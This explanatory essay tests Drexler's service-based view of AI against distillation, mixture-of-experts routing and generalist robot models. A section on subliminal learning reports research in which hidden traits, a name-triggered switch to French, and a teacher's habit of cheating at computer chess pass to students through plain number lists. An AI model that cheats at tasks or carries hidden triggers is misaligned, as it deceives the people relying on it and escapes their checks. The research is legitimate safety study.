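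The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and usually throws away the bad answers. The developer then trains the student to predict the teacher's answer to each prompt, one token at a time. After training, the student can work without the teacher.

The most informative version uses the teacher's full probabilities. At each point in an answer, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). Training reduces the loss

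L = − Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the text contains the German word "Bank", and the teacher gives a 70% chance to "bank" and 30% to "bench". A student that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69, which falls to 0.61 if it learns to say 70% and 30%.

The simpler version uses only the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher chose the token y, the loss is

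L = − log q(y)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by a model. Averaged over many answers, it teaches the same thing as the full version, but each answer shows only one choice. A student might train on several answers containing "bank" before one containing "bench" appears. The simpler version is often the only practical one, because many companies sell access to a model's text without its full probabilities. It also works when the two models divide text into different tokens.

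### Teaching the reasons as well as the answers

When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he cited a new distillation paper as evidence that specialized models could be cheaper and better. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to train versions of T5, an older language model, with 220 million to 11 billion parameters.

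They showed PaLM about ten worked examples of a task, then asked it to give both an answer and its reasons for each new question. The student learned to produce either, with the combined loss

L = L(answer) + λ L(reasons)

where λ sets how much the reasons count. A word at the start of each question told the student which to produce. In use it could give the answer alone, so the extra training did not make it slower.

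Hsieh and colleagues trained a student with 220 million parameters on human-labelled answers and PaLM's reasons. It beat PaLM, a model more than 2,000 times its size, at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On commonsense questions, only the 11-billion-parameter student beat PaLM. This fits Barnett's expectation that some jobs would allow much smaller models than others. When the students had only PaLM's own answers to learn from, they beat it on three of the four tests and fell short on arithmetic problems, where there were just 800 examples.

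The reasons raised the smallest student's score by six percentage points on one test and by less than three on each of the others. Much of the students' advantage over PaLM probably came from training on thousands of examples of a single task, when PaLM had seen ten. These students come close to Drexler's idea of a service, because each did one kind of job and normally returned a short answer.

### DeepSeek's six students

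DeepSeek trained its student models on a much broader range of tasks. Of the 804,745 training examples, about 395,000 were in mathematics, 211,000 in programming, and 21,000 in science and logic. The remaining 178,000 covered general requests such as creative writing and role play.

For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions and kept only the correct ones. It also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. The general examples came partly from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the student models on the text without using R1's token probabilities.

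DeepSeek built the students from existing models, four from Qwen and two from Llama. They have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated trials. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

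| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
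| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, one of the best general models of 2024, on both mathematics tests. Distillation explains only part of this result, because the two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics.

To test whether a small model could learn to reason this well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled one, and also scored lower on the other three tests.

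DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method helps explain the gap. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training favored the attempts that scored above the average for their problem. The full run included more than five million attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve it, whereas a student in distillation sees a correct solution every time. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16.

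Distillation was also cheap. DeepSeek put the computing cost of making the examples at about $10,000. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens of examples would cost about $28,000, and training the smallest about $1,300, based on the usual estimate of training computation and BloombergGPT's cost per FLOP. These figures exclude the cost of the teacher, which included $284,000 for the reinforcement learning that produced R1 and its forerunner, plus the training of their base model.

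### When a small model pays for itself

Barnett expected specialized models to survive because they cost less to run, and thought a company would fine-tune a general model and then compress it as far as the job allowed. Translation might need only a small model, but a system that did a chief executive's job might have to stay general.

Suppose a specialist costs B to build and s per million tokens to run, while a general model costs g per million tokens. For V million tokens, the totals are

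general model: gV

specialist: B + sV

and they are equal when

V = B / (g − s)

Suppose the general model costs $10 per million tokens, the specialist costs $0.10, and building the specialist costs $50,000. The specialist then pays for itself after about 5 billion tokens. A company that processes 100 million tokens a day would break even in about seven weeks, and one that processes 10 million a day would take nearly 17 months.

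In the 2025 translation contest, translating the main test set cost about $250 with Gemini and about $2 with a small general model. At those prices, a company that spent $50,000 on a specialist model as cheap to run as the small one, instead of using Gemini, would recover the money after translating that much text about 200 times.

The specialist may never pay for itself if the general model gets cheaper. If the general model's price drops from $10 to $1, the break-even point rises from 5 billion tokens to about 56 billion. If the price halves every year and the specialist's stays the same, the saving on each token disappears after about six and a half years. In that case, a company that uses less than roughly 10 million tokens a day would never recover its $50,000.

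Frequent new models have a similar effect. If the next general model makes the specialist obsolete after six months, the company has to process about 28 million tokens a day to break even before then. But a better general model can also be a better teacher, and a company that has kept its prompts and tests can probably build the next student for less.

Mistakes may matter more than either. Suppose each job takes 1,000 tokens, and the specialist makes one more mistake per thousand jobs than the general model. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, the extra mistakes cost $10 per million tokens, more than the $9.90 saved.

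The case for small models is strongest where a program repeatedly makes the same kind of request. An agent that handles expense claims might call a model thousands of times to read a date or choose a category, and only occasionally to decide what to do about a strange receipt. Its owner can send the routine calls to a small model and the strange receipts to a general one. This resembles Drexler's picture of services that pass work to one another, though somebody has to make sure the difficult cases reach the right model.

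### What a smaller model loses

DeepSeek published its students' scores only in mathematics, science and programming, so the results do not show how well the students write letters or remember history. Even within those fields, the smallest student kept some abilities much better than others. It achieved 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% of R1's score on the programming test. Its 33.8% on the science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 32-billion-parameter student achieved at least about 87% of R1's score on every test.

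A small model can apparently learn a way of reasoning more easily than it can store many facts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller companion to its reasoning model o1, shows a similar pattern in DeepSeek's comparisons. It scored 63.6 on AIME, against 79.2 for o1, but only 7.0 on a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47.0. Because o1-mini was not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, these scores are evidence about small models more than about distillation.

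A smaller network has less room for the unneeded skills that Drexler expected optimization to remove, but the developer does not choose exactly which skills it loses. The smallest student was weak at science and programming even though DeepSeek had trained it on both. DeepSeek also included general requests in the training examples, so it wasn't trying to make its students narrow.

To find out whether distillation itself removes abilities, testers would have to compare each student with the model it started from, on tasks missing from the distillation examples. Comparing it with the teacher would mix the effect of distillation with the effect of size. Until someone compares a student with its starting model, its owner has little reason to assume that unwanted abilities are gone.

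### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also learn more than its examples appear to contain. Hsieh and colleagues warned that their students would inherit the teacher's biases, which is easy to understand if those biases appear in the teacher's answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, sometimes becomes much more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several of OpenAI's models and in a Qwen model.

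The two models generally need to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

A short calculation shows why the base could matter. Suppose both models begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between them, one small step changes the student's weights by

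δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. If the outputs differ at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the result no longer follows. The calculation is only approximate, and it does not say how much of a trait will arrive.

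*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which the trait shifts which numbers the teacher produces in ways unrelated to their meaning. The shift produces the same trait only in a student with nearly the same internal structure. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make it favor owls.

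Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on behavior reliably. The experiments with open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, training raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard introduction used with the training examples.

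These are good reasons to doubt that every distilled model picks up its teacher's hidden traits. But Nief and colleagues found the effect when models were trained with LoRA, which many companies use, and kept the same system prompt in training and in use, as services often do.

Dubiński and colleagues have since transferred more complicated traits between models. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's lists of numbers. The student answered in French for 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and none of those with men's. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

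The choice between full probabilities and generated text made a large difference in one of their tests. They trained a teacher to imitate a small network with random weights, which no model could have learned to do from the web. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text could explain 38% of the variation in the network's outputs. A student trained on the generated text could explain none of it, though it did learn to answer in the right format. In a different test, however, generated text alone raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. All these students used LoRA, so the results leave open the objection that the effect may vanish with full training.

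DeepSeek's students were probably at little risk of this, since their Qwen and Llama bases differed from R1's. A smaller student normally cannot share its teacher's starting weights. The risk is greater when a company makes several services from one base and trains one of them on text generated by another. Removing suspicious examples may not help, because the numbers in these experiments looked harmless. Using a teacher with a different base is a simpler precaution, but the student can still learn any faults visible in the teacher's answers.

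### Independent in use, dependent in development

A distilled model is more independent than a prompted one. It keeps working if the teacher's owner raises the price or shuts the teacher down, and a bank can run it on its own computers. For the same reason, if DeepSeek corrects a fault in R1, the distilled models keep any version of the fault they learned until someone retrains them.

Developing each of DeepSeek's students, however, required two general models, one to supply its starting weights and one to write its training examples. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond human abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so better students may depend on somebody continuing to pay for better teachers.

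Teacher models like R1 fit into Drexler's framework in the layer of systems that create new services on demand. In 2023 he listed using language models to generate training data among the most striking examples of AI helping to develop AI. R1 did part of that work. Drexler had not expected the system in that layer to be a general model that could also do most of its students' work itself.

Hsieh and colleagues' T5 models, which answer one kind of question, are specialized services in Drexler's sense. DeepSeek's larger students are better described as general models that are cheap to run and particularly strong in mathematics and programming. An owner who wants to use one for a single bounded job still has to restrict its inputs and the systems it can access.

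## DeepSeek-V3 and the division of labour inside one model

Distillation reduces the computation needed to run a model by making the model smaller. A developer can also keep a model large and run only a small part of it at a time. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which it made R1. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In this design, called a mixture of experts, a component called the router picks a few small sub-networks, the "experts", to process each token.

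In 2019 Drexler cited this design as evidence that broad abilities rest on narrower ones. Companies divide their work among specialists, and he thought capable AI systems would do the same. He found it striking that the experts in one of Google's translation networks had specialized during training although nobody had assigned them specialties. He expected the incentives for specialization to grow as tasks became broader and less closely related. If he was right, a large general model might already contain something like a collection of services.

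### Google's translation experts

His example came from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They wanted a network that could absorb more knowledge without more computation for every word. In one series of language models, they increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 but ran only four at a time. Computation per word rose by about 6%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 24%.

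The translation network had 8.7 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as Google's previous one, and it translated better with less than half the computation per step. Drexler credited the design with a thousandfold increase in the translation system's capacity, but increases that large occurred only in the language models.

Shazeer and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment in which Google trained one network on twelve language pairs. The table compares BLEU scores for four of those pairs.

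| Translation | Separate networks | One shared network | One shared network with experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French into English | 36.5 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Korean into English | 25.4 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| English into German | 26.4 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
| English into Korean | 19.8 | 18.4 | 16.6 |

The network with experts beat the separate networks in eight of the twelve pairs. Part of its advantage came from size, since it had more than twice as many parameters as all twelve separate networks combined. The researchers attributed the poor English-to-Korean result to training too often on a small number of examples. Even so, the experiment supports Drexler's point about specialization but weakens his larger case, because dividing the work inside one network made separate networks for each job less useful.

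The evidence that the experts had specialized was also thin. Shazeer and colleagues listed sample phrases for three of the 2,048 experts in one part of the network. One expert responded to words about research and innovation, another to words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly", and the third to the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a vital". None of these specialties resembles a field like chemistry or law, and three examples cannot show how common such specialties were.

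### How the router chooses

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain experts. Each of these has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, from which the router picks eight. Let u be the vector that represents a token when it reaches the experts. Each of the 256 experts has a vector eᵢ of its own, and its score for the token is

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The router takes the eight highest scores and divides each by their total to get the weights gᵢ. The output is

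h = u + E₀(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u)

where E₀ is the shared expert and the sum runs over the chosen eight. If the router had picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

This is much like Drexler's proposed search of task-space for the service nearest to a task, and he listed mixtures of experts among the existing systems that worked this way. But DeepSeek-V3 repeats the search in 58 layers for every token (a word or part of a word), choosing eight experts in each layer, or 464 in total.

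The published figures also show how much of the model every token shares. If R is the number of parameters, in billions, in the experts that the router chooses among, and A is the number in the rest of the model, then

A + R = 671

A + (8/256)R = 37

which gives about 654 for R and 17 for A. So each token uses about 17 billion parameters that it shares with all other tokens, and about 20 billion from the experts chosen for it.

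Without correction, a router tends to pick the same few experts. Those experts get more training, so they improve faster and the router picks them even more often. In one of the 2017 experiments, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load, and the model predicted text noticeably worse than models with balanced loads. Developers usually corrected this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse.

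DeepSeek relies mainly on a different method. It adds a small number bᵢ to each expert's score when the router chooses, but leaves it out when calculating the weights. After each training step, DeepSeek lowers bᵢ by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) compared this method with the usual penalty in a smaller model that used a different scoring function. The busiest expert's load exceeded the average by 94% with the penalty and by 3% with the new method, and the model predicted text about equally well with either. DeepSeek-V3 still has a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text (*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026).

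How a developer balances the load affects what the experts can learn. If every expert has to receive an equal share of the tokens in a chemistry article, none can specialize in chemistry. If the loads only have to balance over a large batch of mixed texts, one expert can process many of the article's tokens and few of a novel's. DeepSeek compared two models with 16 billion parameters and found that experts specialized more by domain in the one that balanced loads over the whole batch. In tests on smaller models, balancing over the batch improved prediction only slightly, lowering the loss from 2.258 to 2.253 in one case.

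How much the experts specialize depends partly on a rule that developers adopted to spread work evenly across their hardware. Specialization can also cause trouble after training, because a few experts may receive most of the work if many customers ask about the same subject at once. DeepSeek therefore runs extra copies of experts.

### What the experts specialize in

Researchers have reached different conclusions about experts in language models, largely because they measured different things. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. The model's developers at the French company Mistral AI recorded which experts processed text from different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, and were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. The router distributed scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and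 philosophy papers among the experts in very similar ways. Only a set of mathematics problems was distributed slightly differently.

*OpenMoE* (2024) also reports that most experts did not specialize by domain or programming language. Specialization by natural language was clearer, and specialization by individual token was the strongest. Some tokens went to the same few experts whatever the surrounding text.

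*OLMoE* (2024) found more specialization by looking at vocabulary. In one layer of the OLMoE model, one expert mainly handled geographical terms and two handled connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore". Another specialized in words for family members and was among the three most active experts on text from books. *OLMoE* concludes that specialization by vocabulary and by domain are closely linked, because each kind of text has its own typical words. The model's experts specialized more by vocabulary than Mixtral's, perhaps partly because OLMoE has many more experts in each layer, so each can take a smaller share of the work.

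*RouterInterp* (2026) repeated Mixtral's test on a newer model. For each expert and each part of the Pile, the researchers calculated

r = p(part | expert) / p(part)

which is the share of the expert's tokens that come from that part, divided by the part's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the expert has no preference. Most experts showed little preference, as in Mixtral.

But an expert with a value near 1 may still be narrowly specialized. Suppose half of all text is scientific papers and half is computer code. An expert might handle only units of measurement in the papers and closing brackets in the code, in equal numbers. Its value of r would be exactly 1 for both kinds of text. *RouterInterp* proposes that experts are often like this, each covering a scattered collection of tiny domains. A test that sorts text by source would not detect this kind of specialization.

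Studies of individual experts support the idea that each handles small tasks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one OLMoE expert that helps complete rare chemical names, another that closes brackets in mathematical formulas, and a third that responds to patent and legal citations. Experts in the early layers mostly dealt with parts of words. Those specialised in a particular field tended to appear deeper in the network, and some of the last ones dealt with formatting.

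*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports evidence of domain-specific experts in ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. It also reports that using this finding to steer four models towards particular domains, without further training, gave better results than fine-tuning. If the steering result holds up, it is stronger evidence than counting tokens, because it suggests that the experts' specialties affect how well the model works.

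According to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a router that chooses once for a whole text tends to group experts by topic, whereas one that chooses for each token produces finer specialties. Developers can also train for the division they want. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training left no clear match between tasks and experts, with or without a balancing penalty. Adding a loss term that encouraged the model to send each task to its own expert made the match clear and left accuracy about the same.

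That result comes from an experiment with known, labelled tasks, and ordinary text has no such labels. Still, it suggests that large models lack an expert for law or medicine mainly because predicting the next token doesn't require one. Drexler was right that networks divide their work without instructions, but the divisions mostly don't match the services people want, and he had less reason to expect that they would.

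### Whether an expert could be a service

A component needs more than specialization to be a service. In Drexler's account, people train separate components in parallel, inspect what passes between them, test each one, and replace it when a better one is available. He also wanted to give each system only the information its task requires, partly to make it harder for systems to collude.

DeepSeek-V3's experts meet hardly any of these conditions. They are all trained together with the router, so each expert learns to do what the others don't. Each expert receives a list of 7,168 numbers and returns another of the same length, and people can't read either list. Engineers can record which experts the router picks, which helps somewhat, but an expert that helps complete chemical names would presumably do so for both medicines and poisons.

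Testing an expert separately would be difficult because there is no independent standard for what it should add to a vector, whereas a tester can judge whether a translation is right. The model also uses these experts in groups of eight. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256, and although DeepSeek's limits on traffic between machines rule some out, no tester could try the rest. Replacing one expert would change the output of every group that includes it, so the developer would have to test the whole model again.

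The information each expert receives isn't restricted either. Before a token reaches the experts in a layer, the network has already mixed in information from earlier in the text. An expert that mainly handles punctuation may therefore receive a vector that also carries information about a patient's illness.

This is the opacity that Drexler warned about in single large systems. In a section heading of his report, he writes that structure comes from composing components, "not partitioning unitary systems". By that standard, the experts in a jointly trained network are weak evidence for CAIS, even though he used them as an example.

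The design also weakens his argument that optimization will remove skills a task doesn't need. An idle expert takes up memory but adds no computation to the token being processed, so removing extra knowledge saves much less. A company with a narrow job could still save memory by deleting experts it never uses. But *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Mixtral used most of its experts fairly evenly, and that training it to follow instructions barely changed the router's choices. A company that adapts such a model to one job may therefore find no obvious experts to delete.

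Discussing the same translation network, Drexler expected developers to choose the best partitions for efficiency and effectiveness, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". He thought a system could benefit from specialized experts without having the clear boundaries that a safety mechanism might need, and he did not claim that divisions of this kind would make a system safe.

### Experts trained separately

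Some mixtures have experts that look more like Drexler's components. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2 on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, combined them with the original in one network, and trained a router to choose among them. Each expert began as a complete language model, so a tester could examine it before the merger.

After the merger, the experts were less clearly divided by subject. The router used the code expert heavily for programming, but for one set of school mathematics problems it used the code expert and the original Llama 2 more than the mathematics expert. It used the mathematics expert more on harder mathematics. Without load balancing, the router in some cases stopped using the code expert altogether, even for programming. An expert's name therefore describes what it was trained on, and the combined model may use it for something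 else.

*Self-MoE* (2024) reports a closer match, with a knowledge expert doing most of the work on knowledge questions and a coding expert most of the work on programming. But its router also combined experts from different fields when that helped, which makes it harder to tell which component is responsible for a mistake.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, comes closest so far to having experts that are separate in Drexler's sense. Organizations can start from a shared public model, so that their experts will work together, and train experts on their own private data without handing the data over. Anyone who runs the combined model can leave an expert out. For example, a hospital could contribute an expert trained on its records and withdraw it if patients objected or the law changed.

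This lets developers train FlexOlmo's experts independently and gives them a practical way to remove one. A tester can also compare the combined model with and without a particular expert, which is more informative than examining an expert in DeepSeek-V3. But the parts still exchange vectors that people can't read, and they all depend on the public model. Training an expert separately also doesn't limit what it receives in use, because the rest of the network still passes it information from the prompt.

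FlexOlmo divides its experts by who owns the data, so the boundary between them can be firmer than one chosen only for efficiency. Removing the hospital's expert removes the parameters that learned from its records, but not the model's medical knowledge, because the public model and the other experts may have learned much of the same material from textbooks and websites. To keep some kind of knowledge out of the whole model, a developer would have to filter the data for every part of it, starting with the base that the experts share.

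## Gato and the robot models that followed it

The experts in DeepSeek-V3 all work on text. Drexler doubted that one architecture would be best for everything, and his examples, such as playing Go and translating, have much less in common than text tasks do. Controlling a robot or playing a video game is a demanding test of that doubt because the model has to choose one action after another as the situation changes, and the movements of an arm are very different from text.

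Success could mean three things. In the earlier formula y = f(θ, c), f is the architecture and θ is the weights. Developers might use one f for every task but train a separate θ for each. They might find a single θ that can do all the tasks. Or they might find that training on many tasks together makes θ better at each task than training on that task alone, in which case they would have little reason to train services separately.

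### Turning actions into tokens

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to find such a θ. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes it as a single Transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

To train one network on all of this data, Gato's developers converted it into a single sequence of tokens. Pieces of text became whole numbers below 32,000, as in a language model. Button presses also became whole numbers, and pictures became rows of small square patches. The developers scaled continuous values, such as joint angles, to lie between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, with tokens numbered from 32,000. A scaled value of 0.5 falls in bin 768, counting from zero, so it becomes token 32,768.

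To start Gato on a control task, a tester gives it part of a successful demonstration as a prompt. Gato then receives an observation, such as a frame from a video game, and predicts the tokens of the next action one at a time. Software converts the tokens into a button press or a movement, and the game or robot supplies the next observation.

Gato learned by imitation. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents performing them and trained Gato on attempts that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained result. One generalist learned from many specialists, the reverse of DeepSeek's distillation, so somebody had to train the specialists first.

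The researchers measured Gato on a scale where acting at random scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%:

100 × (Gato − random) / (specialist − random)

Gato scored above 50% of a specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, or about three quarters. Eight of the 604 appear to be collections of text and pictures, but excluding them barely changes the share. Half of a specialist's score would be too low for most paid services, but one set of weights had clearly learned hundreds of different tasks.

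Gato is less novel as evidence about architecture. Reed and colleagues point out that researchers often used one design for many tasks and trained separate weights for each task, including in the leading programs for board games. In 2017, a network called MultiModel learned eight speech, image and text tasks together, though it had a separate input stage for each kind of data. Drexler cites that work in 2019, but as an example of a mixture of experts. So his doubt was already open to challenge when he published it, at least if "optimal" only means "good enough that researchers don't look for another design".

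### Help from other tasks

Gato gives only weak evidence that training on many tasks together works better than training on them separately. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari games alone, it beat the average human at 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. They suggest that a larger Gato would do better. They kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time, and a small network has to divide its limited capacity among all its tasks.

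Gato's developers also tested whether broad training helps with a new task. They removed four tasks from the training data and trained smaller versions of Gato on everything else, on data from the same family of tasks, or on text and pictures only. They then fine-tuned each version, and a network with no earlier training, on a few demonstrations of each removed task.

Broad training worked best for balancing a pole on a simulated cart and for a simulated assembly task, though for assembly it was only slightly better than training on the same family of tasks alone. Training on text and pictures didn't help with balancing the pole and reduced performance on assembly. In an apple-collecting game set in a three-dimensional maze, training on similar mazes was enough. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the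 other data.

The most impressive result came from a closely related task. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers fine-tuned it to stack blue on green. They used 500 demonstrations from the real robot, which took under three hours to collect, and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

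This pattern fits Drexler's picture of task-space quite well. He wrote that training a service for a task in one setting also trains it for similar tasks elsewhere, and Gato gained most from training on tasks similar to the new one. But a service that extends only to closely related tasks is much less surprising than a network that learns assembly from web pages.

DeepMind's next robot model, *RoboCat* (2023), controlled only robot arms. It learned 240 tasks with simulated and real arms, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task. A fine-tuned version could practise its new task and produce more examples for training the next version of the general model.

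### What a robot can learn from the web

Robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, while text and pictures are plentiful on the web. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way for robots to benefit from this web data, by training existing models that answer questions about pictures to answer with a movement. The resulting vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions.

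RT-2 writes each action as a string of eight numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished, the next three give the change in the hand's position, three more give its rotation, and the last sets how far to open the gripper. Every number except the first is on a scale of 256 steps. The researchers mixed the original web data with demonstrations collected on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, so that the model would retain what it had learned from the web. During robot tasks, the software restricts the model's output to valid action tokens.

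On tasks like those in its robot data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a network of only 35 million parameters that Google had designed for robots. RT-2 did about twice as well as RT-1 with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. On instructions that needed general knowledge, such as moving a can to the person with glasses, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

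The web data taught the robot no new movements. RT-2 could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, but it could reach for and grip the rock only with movements learned from the kitchen demonstrations. RT-2 therefore combined wide knowledge with a narrow job, like Drexler's translator, but a shortage of data limited its skills. Brohan and colleagues proposed overcoming this limit by having robots learn new skills from videos of people. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported that skills from such videos begin to transfer to robots as models grow.

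The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and ran in a data centre, where its size limited it to one to three actions a second.

### Data from other robots

Laboratories had usually trained a separate model for each robot, and often for each task or room. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with more than a million recorded attempts in all. They then trained new versions of RT-1 and RT-2, called RT-1-X and RT-2-X, on data from nine kinds of robot arm.

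The robots differed in their cameras and controls. The researchers resized one camera view from each collection and described every action with seven numbers, but the same seven numbers could produce quite different movements on two robots. The networks had to learn these differences from the data.

Sharing data usually helped laboratories that had little of their own. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. With large datasets, the result depended on the model's size. The table shows success rates in percent.

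| Test | RT-1, trained on one collection | RT-1-X, trained on shared data | RT-2-X, 55 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google's robot | 92 | 73 | 91 |

Training on data shared across robots made the small network worse in all three tests, probably because it lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots at once. The large network avoided this drop in performance, but it clearly beat the RT-1 trained on a single collection only at Stanford. It was also about 1,600 times the size of RT-1 and had learned from web data, so the table can't show how much the other robots' data contributed.

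O'Neill and colleagues tested that better by asking Google's robot to use skills that appeared only in data from the WidowX arm. The original RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%, although both models had 55 billion parameters and were trained on web data. When the researchers removed the main WidowX collection from the training data, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%. That erased about two thirds of the gain, which shows that one robot had benefited from another's data. The shared data gave no advantage with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. The researchers did not test robots that were missing from the training data.

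### A blind comparison

Robot experiments are easy to misjudge because the lighting may change, a cup may be slightly closer to the arm, or a researcher may give a favored model a few extra seconds. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, took unusual care to avoid such errors.

The institute trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own staff's recordings of more than 500 tasks. It then compared the general model as it was, the same model fine-tuned on one task, and a network trained from scratch on that task's data. All three used the same architecture. In the real-world trials, the models ran in random order, and the tester running the robot did not know which one was in control. Before each attempt, the tester arranged the objects on the table to match a picture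 laid over the camera's view.

Each model attempted each task under each set of conditions 50 times on real robots, for 1,800 real-robot attempts in total, and usually 200 times in simulation. These are large samples for robotics, but still too small to reliably detect small differences between models. When success rates are near 50%, 50 attempts per model can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, and 200 attempts only gaps of about 10 or more.

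The table shows how often the fine-tuned general model had a clearly higher success rate than the network trained from scratch. "Changed" means the testers altered something, such as the objects or the robot's workstation.

| Tasks | Conditions | Comparisons | Fine-tuned model clearly better |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| In the general training data, real robots | Usual | 3 | 2 |
| In the general training data, real robots | Changed | 5 | 2 |
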